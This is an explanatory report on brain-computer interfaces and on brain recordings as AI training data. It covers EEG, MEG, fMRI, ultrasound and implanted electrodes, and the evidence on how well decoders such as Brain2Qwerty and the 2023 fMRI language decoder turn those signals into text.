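# Brain-Computer Interfaces and Brain Data as Training Material for AI

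## What do brain recordings measure, and how could a model be trained on them?

A brain-computer interface (BCI) records brain activity and turns it into an output such as text, speech or cursor movement. BCIs already let some people with severe paralysis write, talk and use a computer. Some researchers also train artificial intelligence (AI) models on brain data, meaning recordings of brain activity by any method, including scans of healthy volunteers and recordings from laboratory animals. In *How Much is Brain Data Worth for Machine Learning?*, Lewis, Schwab and Pitkow (2026) ask whether measuring the brain of a person who can do a task would help train a machine to do it.

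### Neurons, spikes and blood flow

Neurons are the brain's signalling cells. A neuron receives input from others at contact points called synapses, and each input slightly shifts the voltage across its membrane. When enough of these shifts coincide, the neuron fires a spike, a brief electrical pulse that travels to other neurons. According to *Review on solving the forward problem in EEG source analysis*, a spike measures 70 to 110 millivolts and lasts about 0.3 milliseconds. The synaptic shifts are smaller, at 0.1 to 10 millivolts, but last 10 to 20 milliseconds.

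Because of that difference in duration, electrodes at a distance pick up mainly synaptic activity. Neighbouring neurons rarely spike at exactly the same instant, so their spikes seldom add up. The slower synaptic shifts overlap in time and add up to a field potential, the summed electrical activity of many neurons near an electrode. *The role of electroencephalography in epilepsy research* traces most of the signal to synapses on pyramidal cells, a common type of cortical neuron. These cells are parallel, so their electric fields reinforce each other. Electroencephalography (EEG), which uses electrodes on the scalp, depends on this effect. A fine electrode inside the tissue can also pick up spikes, which researchers isolate by filtering out the slow part of the signal, as *Electrophysiological correlates of the BOLD signal for EEG‐informed fMRI* explains.

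Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures changes in blood oxygenation rather than electrical activity. When neurons in a region become more active, blood flow to the region rises by more than its oxygen use does. The blood there then contains less oxygen-depleted haemoglobin, which raises the scanner's signal, as *Characterising the Diffusion Functional Signature of Negative BOLD With Interleaved TMS‐fMRI* explains. The signal tracks field potentials more closely than spikes, according to *Theoretical, Technical, and Analytical Foundations*, a review of fMRI methods. *BOLD signal changes can oppose oxygen metabolism across the human cortex* (Epp, Castrillón and colleagues, 2025) reports that the signal and oxygen use can move in opposite directions, so the signal is an imperfect guide to how hard the tissue is working. An AI model trained on fMRI therefore learns from a blood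 response, which may or may not preserve the detail that a given task needs.

### The size of the cortex, and three ways to judge a recording

Most research on brain data and AI concerns the cortex, the folded outer sheet of the brain, which handles much of perception, language, planning and movement. *The uniqueness of the human brain* gives an average of 86 billion neurons for the whole brain and 16 billion for the cortex. Both numbers are uncertain. The same review compares three studies that counted neurons in the cortex and found averages of 10.2, 16.5 and 21 billion. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, points out that the whole-brain figure comes from four male brains. A later study of five female brains found an average of 67 billion, and nobody has a good explanation for the gap.

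The sheet has an area of about 2,038 square centimetres across both hemispheres, equal to a square with sides of about 45 centimetres, according to an estimate for women's brains used in *The human cerebellum has almost 80% of the surface area* (Sereno, Diedrichsen and colleagues, 2020). Dividing 16 billion neurons by this area gives roughly 80,000 under each square millimetre. This is only an average. *The human cerebral cortex is neither one nor many* (Ribeiro, Ventura-Antunes and colleagues, 2013), a study of slices from one hemisphere, found that neurons are packed differently at the back of the cortex than in the rest.

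Three properties determine what a recording method can show. Spatial resolution is the smallest piece of tissue the method can distinguish from its neighbour. For a scanner, this is the voxel, a small block of tissue containing very many neurons. Time resolution is the shortest gap between two events that the method can distinguish. Coverage is how much of the brain the method records at once. Existing methods trade these off. Oota, Chen and colleagues (2024) note in their survey *Deep Neural Networks and Brain Alignment* that fMRI locates activity well but typically takes one to four seconds to scan the whole brain, while EEG is fast but locates activity poorly.

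A device can span a patch of cortex and still miss nearly every neuron in it, so its coverage is easy to overstate. *An accurate and rapidly calibrating speech neuroprosthesis* (Card, Wairagkar and colleagues, 2024) describes an implant 3.2 millimetres square with 64 electrodes, each of which records one neuron or a few. At the average density, about 800,000 neurons lie beneath a patch of that size. Claims of "whole-cortex recording" therefore need to specify the resolution. fMRI already records the whole cortex by region, but recording it neuron by neuron would mean capturing billions of separate signals.

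### From an electrode to a word

*Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* (Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues, 2026) describes a speech BCI used by a man with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), which had left him paralysed and barely able to speak intelligibly. He has four of these 64-electrode implants in the part of his cortex that controls the muscles of speech.

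When he tries to say a word, the equipment samples the voltage at all 256 electrodes 30,000 times a second. Software keeps only the frequencies at which spikes appear and subtracts the noise shared by electrodes on the same implant. It logs a spike whenever an electrode's voltage dips by more than 4.5 times its usual fluctuation. Over each 20 milliseconds, it counts the spikes and averages the signal's power, which gives two numbers per electrode, or 512 in all. A neural network takes a run of these sets and, every 80 milliseconds, produces probabilities for the 39 phonemes (basic speech sounds) of American English, plus silence and a technical "blank". Language models then search a vocabulary of more than 125,000 words for those that best fit the phonemes, and the most likely word appears on his screen.

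The latest version got 99.2% of words right when the researchers prompted the sentences. In his own conversations over almost two years, the man judged 53% of sentences to be exactly right at the first attempt. Some of this accuracy comes from text rather than the brain, because the language models supply knowledge of which words tend to follow which. In their earlier study, Card and colleagues therefore also reported a "raw" phoneme error rate, measured before any language model processed the output.

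The team first pretrained the system's phoneme network, which means giving it a long initial round of training on a large body of data. They used all earlier recordings with known sentences, and the training took 24 to 36 hours on one graphics processor. Because the signals from an implant drift over time, the system then kept fine-tuning the network while the man talked. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller and more specific set of data, in this case a mixture of that day's sentences and those of three earlier days.

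### Encoding models and decoders

The phoneme network is a decoder: a model that goes from brain activity to words, images or movements. An encoding model goes the other way and predicts brain activity from what a person sees, hears or does. The simplest kind, which Berezutskaya, Saive and colleagues (2022), in *How does artificial intelligence contribute to iEEG research?*, describe, is a weighted sum:

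$$Y = XB + \varepsilon$$

Here $Y$ contains the recorded responses, with one row for each moment and one column for each electrode or voxel. $X$ contains the features of the stimulus at the same moments, $B$ contains the weights that link features to responses, and $\varepsilon$ is random noise. Fitting the model means finding the weights that minimize the prediction errors.

Suppose a woman listens to a story while one electrode records. An encoding model predicts the electrode's response to each second of sound from its loudness and the number of words in it, with fitted weights of 2 and 0.5. For a new second with a loudness of 3 and two words, it predicts a response of 2 × 3 + 0.5 × 2 = 7. A decoder must work out the loudness and the word count from the 7, and it can't do this with one electrode because a loudness of 2.5 with four words also gives 7. A second electrode with weights in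 a different ratio would let it find both values, which is one reason decoders need many channels.

Researchers usually fit an encoding model on 80 to 90% of the data and test it on the rest, often scoring it by the correlation between predicted and recorded responses. The features in $X$ can be hand-picked, or they can be the internal activity of an AI model given the same story or picture. In the second case, the score measures the AI model's brain alignment. "Alignment" here means only that the model's activity predicts brain responses, so a high score is not evidence that the model's goals are good.

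Even a perfect model can't predict every response exactly, because a neuron's response to the same stimulus varies. The noise ceiling is an estimate of the best score any model could get, and researchers can calculate it by repeating stimuli. In *Learning From Brains How to Regularize Machines*, Li, Brendel and colleagues (2019) showed mice 5,100 images in each experiment, 100 of them ten times each. For each neuron, they calculated how much its average response varied between images (the signal variance, $\sigma^2$) and how much its response to the same image varied between repeats (the noise variance, $\eta^2$). A model that predicted every average response exactly would still explain only $\sigma^2/(\sigma^2+\eta^2)$ of the variance in single responses. If the signal and noise variances are equal, this ceiling is 50%, so a model that explains 40% of the variance has explained 80% of what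 any model could.

### Three routes from a recording into training

Brain data can enter the training of an AI model as a target, as a constraint or as a reward.

A brain recording can serve as a target that the model learns to predict. For example, researchers can add an output to a network that already processes speech and train the network to predict the brain activity of people who heard the same speech. Brain-tuning is training of this kind applied to an existing AI model so that its internal activity predicts brain recordings better. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) suggests a more ambitious version, in which a language model would generate hidden "brain tokens" and then write its text based on them. The paper argues that neural data reflect how a person reached a decision as well as the decision itself.

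A recording used as a constraint shapes the model's internal activity without requiring the model to reproduce any neuron's response. Li and colleagues calculated how similarly the mouse cortex responded to the two images in each pair. They then trained an image classifier with a penalty that grew with the difference between that similarity and the similarity of the classifier's own internal responses to the pair. Similarities from single recordings were too noisy to use, correlating at only 0.39 with the averages over repeats. The team instead used similarities from the responses predicted by an encoding model, which correlated at 0.73.

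The reward route uses the brain's reaction to what a model does. Kapitonova and Ball (2026), in *Distilling Neural Population Geometry into Transformers and GRUs for Motor Control*, cite experiments that trained robots using EEG signals of a person noticing an error. *A New Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) proposes a similar method for large general-purpose models, in which brain signals of reward would count alongside people's explicit ratings and signs of negative emotion would count against an output. This route normally requires someone to wear a sensor and watch the machine, whereas targets and constraints can come from recordings that a laboratory made years earlier for another purpose.

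For targets and constraints, the usual training objective has two terms:

$$L(\theta) = L_{\text{task}}(\theta) + \lambda \, L_{\text{brain}}(\theta)$$

The symbol $\theta$ stands for all the adjustable numbers in the model. A loss $L$ measures error, and training changes $\theta$ to reduce it. The task loss, $L_{\text{task}}$, is the error on the ordinary job, such as labeling a photograph correctly. The brain-prediction loss, $L_{\text{brain}}$, is the mismatch between predicted and recorded responses, or between the two sets of similarities. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much the brain-prediction loss counts relative to the task loss. The recordings have no effect when $\lambda$ is zero, and when it is very large the model matches the recordings well but classifies badly. With a reward signal, training instead changes $\theta$ to increase the sum of the task reward and the weighted brain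 reward.

There is no agreed way to set $\lambda$. Federer, Zylberberg and colleagues (2019), in *Improved object recognition using neural networks*, kept adjusting it to hold the two terms in a fixed ratio, and in most runs dropped the brain term after the first 10 of 100 passes through the data. Kapitonova and Ball phased the brain term in gradually and tried 40 strengths. The two terms can use different stimuli. Li and colleagues alternated between batches of labelled photographs from a standard collection and batches of images that the mice had seen. The brain term is used only during training, so the finished model runs without any recording.

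If the model with the extra term does better, the content of the recordings may not be the reason. Almost any additional constraint can stop a network from fitting accidental patterns in its training data, and sometimes even noise can. Researchers test for this with a shuffled control, a comparison model trained on the same recordings after their match to the stimuli has been broken. Federer and colleagues reassigned the images separately for each neuron, which keeps every neuron's range of firing rates but also scrambles the patterns across neurons. Kapitonova and Ball, who trained a simulated arm on recordings from monkeys, moved whole stretches of cortical activity from one reaching movement to another and left each stretch intact. Their control is stricter because it removes only the correspondence between activity and movement.

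### Three claims that are easy to confuse

The claim that brain data improves AI can mean that it improves BCIs, models of the brain, or AI in general, and each of these claims needs its own evidence.

Brain data clearly improves BCIs, because it is the only input their decoders have. After 30 minutes of recordings, Card and colleagues' 2024 system could handle a vocabulary of 50 words. With another 1.4 hours of data, it reached 90.2% accuracy on a 125,000-word vocabulary, and further training raised that to 97.5%.

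A model of the brain is better if it comes closer to the noise ceiling on recordings it was not trained on. Such a model may be useful only for neuroscience. Kapitonova and Ball describe an earlier network whose builders fitted some of its units to the firing of individual neurons. It reproduced neural activity better at cycling speeds absent from its training, but its builders did not show that it controlled movement better.

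The claim that brain recordings can improve general AI is the hardest to support. A model trained on recordings, but given no brain signals once in use, must beat both an identical model trained without them and one trained on shuffled recordings. To be worth the money, it should also beat a model trained with the same budget spent on more ordinary data. Lewis and colleagues call the gains reported so far modest and hard to interpret. A model can also improve without learning anything about a brain. Federer and colleagues improved object recognition by training with monkey brain recordings, but also by training with random numbers that had the same statistics.

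## What can be recorded from outside the skull?

Implants require brain surgery, so few people have them. Anyone who wants brain data from thousands of volunteers has to record through the skull. EEG and magnetoencephalography (MEG) measure the electric and magnetic fields that neurons produce. fMRI, near-infrared imaging and functional ultrasound measure changes in the brain's blood supply.

### Electric and magnetic fields

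The currents behind an EEG signal spread through brain tissue, fluid and bone on their way to the scalp, so each electrode picks up a blend of activity from several centimetres of cortex. It also picks up voltages from the eyes, the jaw muscles and nearby power lines. EEG caps are light and cheap, but this noise makes the signals hard to decode. *Brain-to-Text Decoding* (Lévy, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) cites a public benchmark in which EEG decoders correctly identified which of four movements a person was imagining 43.3% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

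MEG measures the magnetic fields that accompany the same currents. Bone barely distorts these fields, and MEG has less noise relative to its signal than EEG does. MEG still can't locate activity exactly, because different arrangements of active neurons can produce the same pattern at the sensors. *Ultrasound imaging of the brain* (2026), a post by Aleph, a company developing a rival method, argues that even millions of sensors would not remove the blur in EEG and MEG, because the blur comes from the way the fields spread.

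The brain's magnetic fields are many millions of times weaker than the Earth's. Conventional MEG sensors detect them with superconductors cooled by liquid helium, so the person sits still under a large fixed helmet in a shielded room. Newer optically pumped sensors shine a laser through a vapour of atoms, and the light that gets through changes with the magnetic field. These sensors don't need liquid helium, can sit closer to the scalp and are small enough to mount on a helmet that moves with the head. The wearer usually still has to stay in a shielded room.

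### Blood flow

fMRI measures changes in blood that take seconds to follow neural activity and last for several more. In speech, each image therefore reflects every word in a window of several seconds (*Decoding individual words from non-invasive brain recordings across 723 participants*, 2024). fMRI also covers structures deep beneath the cortex. *The Capacity of Thought* (Suvakovic, Grant-Richards and colleagues, 2026) used scans with about 100,000 voxels, taken every two seconds. In a brain of about 1.2 litres, each voxel would be a little over 2 millimetres wide. A voxel full of cortex would hold about 400,000 neurons at the average density given earlier. The scanner weighs several tonnes, so it can't be worn.

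Near-infrared imaging, or fNIRS, measures a similar blood response with light. Small lamps shine through the scalp, and detectors a few centimetres away measure the light that returns. Haemoglobin absorbs different wavelengths depending on whether it carries oxygen, so the returning light shows how the blood's oxygen content has changed. Tissue scatters the light heavily, which limits the method to the outer centimetre or two of the brain and blurs the picture. But the equipment fits in a cap. Alexander Huth, who led the best-known fMRI language decoder, expects his approach to work with fNIRS at a lower resolution, according to Fierce Network's *UT Austin*.

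### Ultrasound and the skull

Functional ultrasound sends sound pulses into the brain and records the echoes from moving red blood cells. Software compares many frames to find where blood volume is changing. *Applications of functional ultrasound brain-computer interfaces in neurological diseases* (Zhang, 2026) gives its resolution as about 100 micrometres. The technique produces an image every 200 to 500 milliseconds, but the slow response of the blood limits its effective time resolution to one or two seconds. *Functional ultrasound imaging from scratch* (Mineault, 2026) estimates that the technique, which needs no magnet, could eventually resolve detail ten times finer than fMRI in each direction, or 1,000 times as many voxels.

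Ultrasound doesn't pass easily through the skull, and the human recordings of brain activity that Mineault describes avoided sending it through bone. Researchers made some during brain surgery and others in a patient who, after reconstructive surgery, had a skull implant that lets sound through. Aleph also says that the impressive functional results of recent years came with the skull removed. In June 2026 the company published an image of the blood vessels in a living person's brain, taken through an intact skull with the help of microbubbles in the blood. The image shows where the vessels are but doesn't show neural activity.

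Investors are funding attempts to close this gap. Bridge Neurotech raised $13.5 million in October 2026 to read the brain with ultrasound without surgery, according to *‘The pieces are finally in place’* (Constantin, 2026). But nobody has established that ultrasound can decode language, even with an opening in the skull. *Brain-to-Language Decoding* (Yang, Duan and colleagues, 2026), a survey with a registry of 920 entries, found only feasibility studies and work that maps which brain regions respond to language.

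The table compares the methods. The ultrasound figures come from Zhang, and the fMRI figures follow from the scans that Suvakovic and colleagues used. The spatial figures for EEG, MEG and fNIRS are rules of thumb, because the blur depends on how deep the active tissue is and what else is active.

| Method | Signal | Spatial resolution | Time resolution | Coverage | Wearable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
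| EEG | Electric fields | Roughly 10–30 mm | About 1 ms | Most of the cortex, weakly at depth | Yes |
| MEG, cooled sensors | Magnetic fields | Roughly 5–10 mm near the surface | About 1 ms | Most of the cortex, weakly at depth | No |
| MEG, optically pumped sensors | Magnetic fields | Similar or somewhat better | A few ms | Depends on the number of sensors | Yes, usually in a shielded room |
| fMRI | Blood oxygenation | About 2–3 mm | One image per 2,000 ms; the response lasts several seconds | Whole brain | No |
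| fNIRS | Blood oxygenation | Roughly 10–30 mm | Several thousand ms | Outer cortex under the sensors | Yes |
| Functional ultrasound | Blood volume | About 0.1 mm | 1,000–2,000 ms | Tissue within the probe's view | Not yet through an intact skull |

### The 2023 fMRI decoder

fMRI is slow, but it gave the first striking demonstration of decoding continuous language from outside the skull. NIH's *Brain decoder turns a person's brain activity into words* (2023) describes the work by Jerry Tang, Huth and two colleagues at the University of Texas at Austin. They scanned three people while each listened to 16 hours of spoken stories and built a separate decoder for each person.

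Suvakovic and colleagues explain that the method runs an encoding model in reverse. GPT-1, an early language model, turns the words of a story into numbers that represent their meaning in context. A weighted sum of these numbers predicts each voxel's response, with extra terms to account for the delay in blood flow. To decode a new scan, a language model generates several possible next words, and the encoding model predicts the brain response to each resulting text. The decoder keeps the candidates whose predicted responses best match the scan, then extends them by another word.

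The fMRI decoder's output usually captured the gist but not the exact wording. When one participant heard "I don't have my driver's license yet", the decoder produced "she has not even started to learn to drive yet". Word error rate is the number of words to change, add or delete, as a share of the words in the correct text. The fMRI decoder's rate was 92 to 94%, according to The Decoder's *Meta's non-invasive brain-to-text AI is closing the gap with surgical implants*.

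Tang and colleagues also showed that the decoder could identify which of five short stories a person was imagining and could roughly describe silent films that a person was watching. It failed when they applied one person's decoder to another person's scans, and when listeners deliberately named animals in their heads or told themselves a different story. These failures matter for privacy. They are also evidence that the decoder was using brain activity, because if the language model had produced the output alone, switching to another person's scans would have made no difference.

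### Brain2Qwerty

Meta's Brain2Qwerty project uses the faster signals of EEG and MEG to decode typing. Lévy and colleagues asked 35 healthy volunteers to read short Spanish sentences one word at a time, then type each sentence from memory without seeing what they typed. Twenty volunteers did this with EEG and 20 with MEG, including five who did both, for a little under an hour per device.

The first version of the decoder takes the half-second of signal around each keystroke and guesses which key the person pressed. A second network revises the guesses using the whole sentence. A small language model, trained on letter sequences from Spanish Wikipedia, then corrects the spelling. The character error rate, the equivalent of the word error rate for letters, averaged 32% with MEG and 67% with EEG. With MEG, it ranged from 19% for the best participant to 45% for the worst. The version later published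 in *Nature Neuroscience* gives slightly lower averages of 29% with MEG and 65% with EEG, according to The Decoder.

Brain2Qwerty seems to decode mainly finger movements. Its wrong letters tended to be close to the right ones on the keyboard. It also needed the exact time of each keystroke, which a paralysed person can't provide.

In *Accurate Decoding of Natural Sentences from Non-Invasive Brain Recordings* (2026), Zhang, Levy and colleagues removed the need for keystroke times. Nine people typed 22,000 sentences while being recorded with MEG for 10 hours each. An encoder turns the continuous signal into letters, a second network groups the letters into words, and a fine-tuned language model, Qwen3, writes the final sentence. The word error rate averaged 39% and was 22% for the best participant. Meta's *From Brain Waves to Words* (2026) compares the average with 92% for other non-invasive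 methods.

The language model does not improve everything. The Decoder reports these averages for version 2 and two simpler alternatives:

| System | Word error rate | Character error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder alone | 55% | 28% |
| Encoder with a letter-sequence model, as in version 1 | 43% | 26% |
| Version 2, with Qwen3 | 39% | 31% |

Qwen3 gets more words right but more letters wrong, because it writes a fluent sentence even when the signal is too weak to support one. One participant typed "cars are not allowed on this road", and the system produced "had she not fallen down the stairs". Garbled letters would at least have shown the reader that something had gone wrong. The encoder's 28% is still good evidence that MEG carries information about typing, since the encoder doesn't use a language model.

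*Text Without Typing* reports that the encoder's character error rate fell from roughly 50% with 20 hours of training data to roughly 25% with 90 hours. Pooling data across people also lowered the median participant's word error rate, from 66.5% when the system trained on that person alone to 47.8% when it trained on all nine. Zhang and colleagues suggest that more recording could partly close the gap with implants. If every 4.5-fold increase in data cut the character error rate by another 25 percentage points, the rate would reach zero at about 400 hours. The improvement therefore has to slow at some point, but the published results don't show where.

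Implants still perform far better than recording from outside the skull. *Restoring rapid natural bimanual typing with a neuroprosthesis after paralysis* reports typing at 22 words a minute with a word error rate of 1.6%. In addition, Brain2Qwerty's results come from healthy people who were actually moving their fingers. Meta says version 2 can decode in real time, but The Decoder says the system has not reached real-time use.

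### Fluent text from an empty signal

A decoder that contains a language model has two sources of information: the recording and the words that came before. In a simplified decoder, they combine like this:

$$P(w \mid b, c) \propto P(b \mid w)\,P(w \mid c)$$

The left side is the probability that the next word is $w$, given the brain recording $b$ and the preceding words $c$. On the right, $P(b \mid w)$ measures how well the recording fits the word. $P(w \mid c)$ is the language prior, the probability that the language model assigns to the word from the preceding words alone.

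Suppose a person hears a story that has reached the words "a cup of", and the language model gives "tea" a probability of 60% and "milk" 20%. The decoder will choose "milk" only if the recording fits "milk" more than three times as well as it fits "tea". If the recording is pure noise, it fits every word equally well and doesn't affect the choice. The decoder then chooses "tea", which is fluent and often correct.

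To test for this, researchers run a blind control, in which they remove the brain signal, leave everything else in place and see whether the score drops. Suvakovic and colleagues ran this control on a decoder that feeds fMRI scans into Llama 3.2, a language model with a billion parameters. They left the language model's weights unchanged and trained new layers to pass it information from the scans. A model that can predict the next word from text may learn little from a noisy scan, so they also hid half of the text prompt during training.

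In one test, the decoder had to pick the correct next word from 100 candidates. It succeeded 42.86% of the time, compared with 1% for guessing. When the researchers replaced all the fMRI input with zeros, it still scored about 43%, so the scans had contributed nothing useful. The researchers think the model did respond to the scans but had too little data to learn anything reliable from them. The test may have been small, since 42.86% is 15 out of 35, and the 54.29% they report for placing the right word in the top ten is 19 out of 35.

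Other decoders of this kind may still draw information from EEG. *Brain-CLIPLM*, a 2026 study of people reading, extracts a few keywords from EEG and then has a language model build a sentence around them. It reports that the EEG contributed information about the specific sentence being read, beyond what the language model could supply.

Even without a language model, a decoder can gain accuracy from information other than the brain signal. In *Towards decoding individual words from non-invasive brain recordings*, d’Ascoli, Bel and colleagues (2025) trained a decoder on EEG and MEG from 723 people who read or listened to five million words in total. The decoder takes three seconds of signal from the start of each word and decodes all the words of a sentence together. This raised accuracy by about half compared with decoding each word alone.

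Jayalath and Parker Jones (2026), in *Removing Timing Shortcuts Improves Non-Invasive Brain-to-Text*, traced most of this gain to word timing. Successive words usually start less than three seconds apart, so their windows overlap. By matching the overlapping parts, a network can infer how long each word lasted, and a very short word is more likely to be "the" than "yesterday". They tested this on one person who had listened to about 80 hours of speech under MEG, scoring the decoder on the 50 most frequent words. It got 22.3% right with real MEG and 22.0% with artificial signals that had the same overlaps but contained no brain activity. When it decoded real MEG one word at a time, and so could not use the shortcut, its score fell to 9.5%, still well above the 2% expected from guessing.

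Removing the shortcut made the decoder more useful. Jayalath and Parker Jones averaged its predictions over several recordings of the same word and added a language model. On 100 sentences that a patient might need, the word error rate fell from 65.6% with one recording per word to 36.6% with five. The task was much easier than decoding conversation because the vocabulary had only 92 words and the decoder knew when each word began and how many words the sentence contained.

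Few patients could sit through 80 hours of recording. *MEG-XL*, an earlier model by the same two researchers, is first trained on other people's recordings. According to its abstract, it can then match an ordinary decoder with about one hour of a new person's data instead of 50. *Technical Report MEG2text* (2026), which tried to improve on MEG-XL, had to correct defects in the released training and evaluation code. The field is young enough that such results may still change. Shortly before this work, *Unlocking Non-Invasive Brain-to-Text* (Jayalath, Landau and Parker Jones) stated that earlier non-invasive systems had not beaten chance on standard measures.

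### Conduit's 10,000 hours

Conduit, a start-up in San Francisco, is trying to solve these problems with much more data. According to Tom's Hardware's *Basement AI lab captures 10,000 hours of brain scans*, the company says it collected about 10,000 hours of recordings from "thousands of unique individuals" in six months. That is more than 100 times the data behind Brain2Qwerty's second version, though from less precise sensors. "Thousands" means at least 2,000 people, so the average would be no more than about five hours each.

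Conduit's participants sit in small booths for two hours and talk or type freely with a language model. The company started with rigid tasks but found that bored participants gave worse data. It built its own headsets, which combine EEG, fNIRS and other sensors. The headsets used to collect training data weigh about four pounds (1.8 kilograms). Conduit plans to make lighter ones for users once its models show which sensors matter.

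The company first tried to eliminate electrical noise, and for a time ran the booths on batteries. It returned to mains power because scale had made the noise less important. The company says its model began to work across different people, booths and equipment after 4,000 to 5,000 hours. A booking system with dynamic pricing and overbooking keeps the headsets in use for 20 hours a day. Between May and October, the cost of each additional usable hour fell by about 40%.

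Naomi Bashkansky left OpenAI, where she had worked on alignment and model safety, to join Conduit in July 2026. In a post explaining why she joined, quoted in Ynetnews' *Chess prodigy leaves OpenAI to build startup turning thoughts directly into text*, she predicts that thought will become the main way of communicating with AI within a couple of years. She expects that by 2030 AI companies will train their models to accept Conduit's encoded brain signals directly, so that a user could send a mental image without putting it into words. She argues that Conduit needs orders of magnitude more data than academic laboratories have ever collected, and says that she trusts "the scaling laws, which have held for many doublings".

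An error rate would settle the matter, but Conduit has not published one for free-form thought, according to WorldPing's *Inside the race to create AI telepathy*, a summary of an August 2026 report. Conduit's model tries to decode what people mean in the seconds before they speak or type. A language model can already predict fairly well what a person will say next from the conversation so far, so a convincing test would need a blind control with the same conversation and no brain signal. The test would also have to rule out muscle activity, which EEG picks up, because the jaw and fingers begin to move before any sound or keystroke.

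Bashkansky argues that decoding need not be perfect. She compares a brain signal to an imprecise GPS reading, which becomes accurate when combined with a map and a route. The comparison is fair, but the GPS reading has to improve on what the map and route would give alone. There is no public evidence on whether the brain signal does this in Conduit's decoder.

### Merge Labs

Merge Labs wants a better signal rather than more of the existing kind. In January 2026 OpenAI announced that it had joined the company's first funding round, which Bloomberg put at $252 million, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI invests in brain-computer interface developer Merge Labs* (2026). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, co-founded Merge in a personal capacity.

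The company plans to connect with neurons "using molecules instead of electrodes", to send and receive information with methods such as ultrasound, and to avoid implants in brain tissue. That wording does not rule out a device in or under the skull. Molecules are attractive because ultrasound currently detects only blood. Mineault notes that gene therapies might one day let ultrasound measure neural activity directly, which would remove the delay of a second or more that comes with measuring blood.

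Much of Merge's plan has not yet been demonstrated in people. Ultrasound has recorded human brain activity through openings and windows in the skull, and Aleph has imaged blood vessels through intact bone. Merge would have to record a functional signal at high bandwidth and, if it relies on gene therapy, get the molecules safely into human neurons. OpenAI's *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026) reports no experimental results. It says that OpenAI will work with Merge on scientific foundation models (large general-purpose models for research), and that AI will speed up the design of the device and help interpret its noisy signals. It does not mention using Merge's recordings to train OpenAI's own models.

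## What can implants record?

An electrode inside the skull avoids the blurring caused by bone and scalp, but what it can record still depends on how close it is to the neurons. In Scientific American's *What It’s like to Live with a Brain Chip*, the engineer Douglas Weber compares recording neurons to listening for one conversation in a packed stadium. A distant listener hears only the crowd. Spikes fade so quickly with distance that an electrode usually has to be within about a tenth of a millimetre of a neuron to pick it out. To get that close, surgeons have to push the electrode into the brain, which damages the tissue.

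### Electrodes inside the cortex

The Utah array is a small silicon chip covered in stiff needles, each with an electrode at its tip. Surgeons have implanted it in research volunteers since 2004. The speech BCI described earlier uses four of these arrays, with needles 1.5 millimetres long and 0.4 millimetres apart. If each tip picks up neurons within a tenth of a millimetre, the tips together sample about a fifth of the thin layer of cortex they reach, and none of the layers above or below it. The array's wires run to metal connectors that stick out through the scalp, which restricts movement and raises the risk of infection.

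Neuralink, Elon Musk's BCI company, uses flexible threads instead of needles. Its N1 implant is about the size of a US quarter and sits in a hole in the skull. According to Popular Science's *Neuralink admits patient’s brain implant is partially ‘retracted’*, a surgical robot inserts 64 threads, each thinner than a hair and carrying 16 electrodes (1,024 in total), a few millimetres into the cortex. The implant sends data by radio, so nothing passes through the skin. Flexible threads can move with the brain, but they can also slip out.

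Paradromics, a company in Texas, returned to stiff electrodes and kept wireless transmission. Its Connexus implant has 421 fine metal electrodes on a module less than a centimetre across. A lead under the skin connects the module to a transmitter in the chest.

Neuropixels probes give the most detailed view of human neurons, but only briefly. Each probe is a silicon needle about as thin as a hair, with electrodes along its length. The version surgeons have used most in people has 960 electrodes and can record from 384 at once. A probe can pass through every layer of the cortex and record dozens of neurons, sometimes more than a hundred. Surgeons insert it in people who are already having a brain operation, usually for epilepsy, a tumour or a movement disorder, and remove it after tens of minutes. The brain moves with each heartbeat and breath, so neurons shift relative to the electrodes and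 software has to keep track of them.

### Electrodes on the surface and in blood vessels

Electrocorticography (ECoG) uses electrodes that lie on the brain without entering it. It causes little damage and gives sharper signals than EEG, but each electrode records the combined activity of many neurons. Precision Neuroscience's Layer 7, a thin film that surgeons can slide through a narrow slit in the skull, has 1,024 electrodes spread over about 1.5 square centimetres. At the average neuron density given earlier, about 12,000 neurons lie beneath each electrode's share of the surface. In 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared the film for up to 30 days of use. Most recordings with it come from people having brain surgery.

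Engineers at Columbia University and their collaborators packed many more electrodes into a smaller area. *A wireless subdural-contained brain–computer interface* (2025) describes a chip 12 millimetres square and less than 0.05 millimetres thick, which bends to fit the brain's surface. The electrodes cover an area of 6.8 by 7.4 millimetres.

The chip can read only 1,024 of its 65,536 electrodes at once, because its radio link can't carry more. Each reading takes 12.5 bits, including the bits used for error correction and timing, and the chip reads each electrode 8,475 times a second:

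$$1{,}024 \times 8{,}475 \times 12.5 \approx 108 \text{ million bits per second}$$

That fills the link, and reading every electrode at the same rate would need one 64 times as fast. Researchers therefore have to choose between detail and coverage. A block of 1,024 neighbouring electrodes covers less than one square millimetre. To span the whole rectangle, the chip reads 256 electrodes spaced more than 0.4 millimetres apart. The team's detailed map of one quarter of the chip combined 16 recordings made over eight days.

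Even with electrodes this close together, the animal experiments did not resolve single neurons or show spiking on a large scale. In human cortex, only about 60 neurons would lie beneath each electrode's share of the surface, but their fields spread sideways. Still, when a monkey looked at dots on a screen, a decoder located the dots more accurately using all the electrodes in a block than at a quarter of that resolution. The team suggests that future versions could record only field potentials, which change more slowly than spikes. The chip could then read each electrode less often and use the spare bandwidth to read more electrodes.

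Synchron's Stentrode, a mesh tube with 16 electrodes, can be implanted without opening the skull. Doctors thread it through a vein in the neck into a large vein that runs over the top of the brain, where it expands against the vessel wall next to the motor cortex. The wall separates the electrodes from the neurons, so the device picks up only broad changes in activity. These are enough for a person to make selections on a screen by attempting a movement. Doctors can only place the device where there is a large enough vein.

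| Device | Channels read at once | Area covered | Single neurons? | How long recordings have lasted | Evidence from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utah array | 64 to 96 per array | About 10–16 mm² per array | Yes, one or a few per electrode | Nearly 2 years of daily life in the best speech study; longer in some other volunteers | Home users |
| Neuralink N1 | Up to 1,024 | Scattered points beneath a coin-sized opening | Yes | More than a year, with many electrodes lost in the first participant | Home users |
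| Paradromics Connexus | Up to 421 | A patch less than 1 cm across | Yes | Over 4 years in sheep; months in a person | Sheep and a first long-term human participant |
| Precision Layer 7 | 1,024 | About 150 mm² | No | Usually minutes to hours; cleared for 30 days | Mostly surgery patients |
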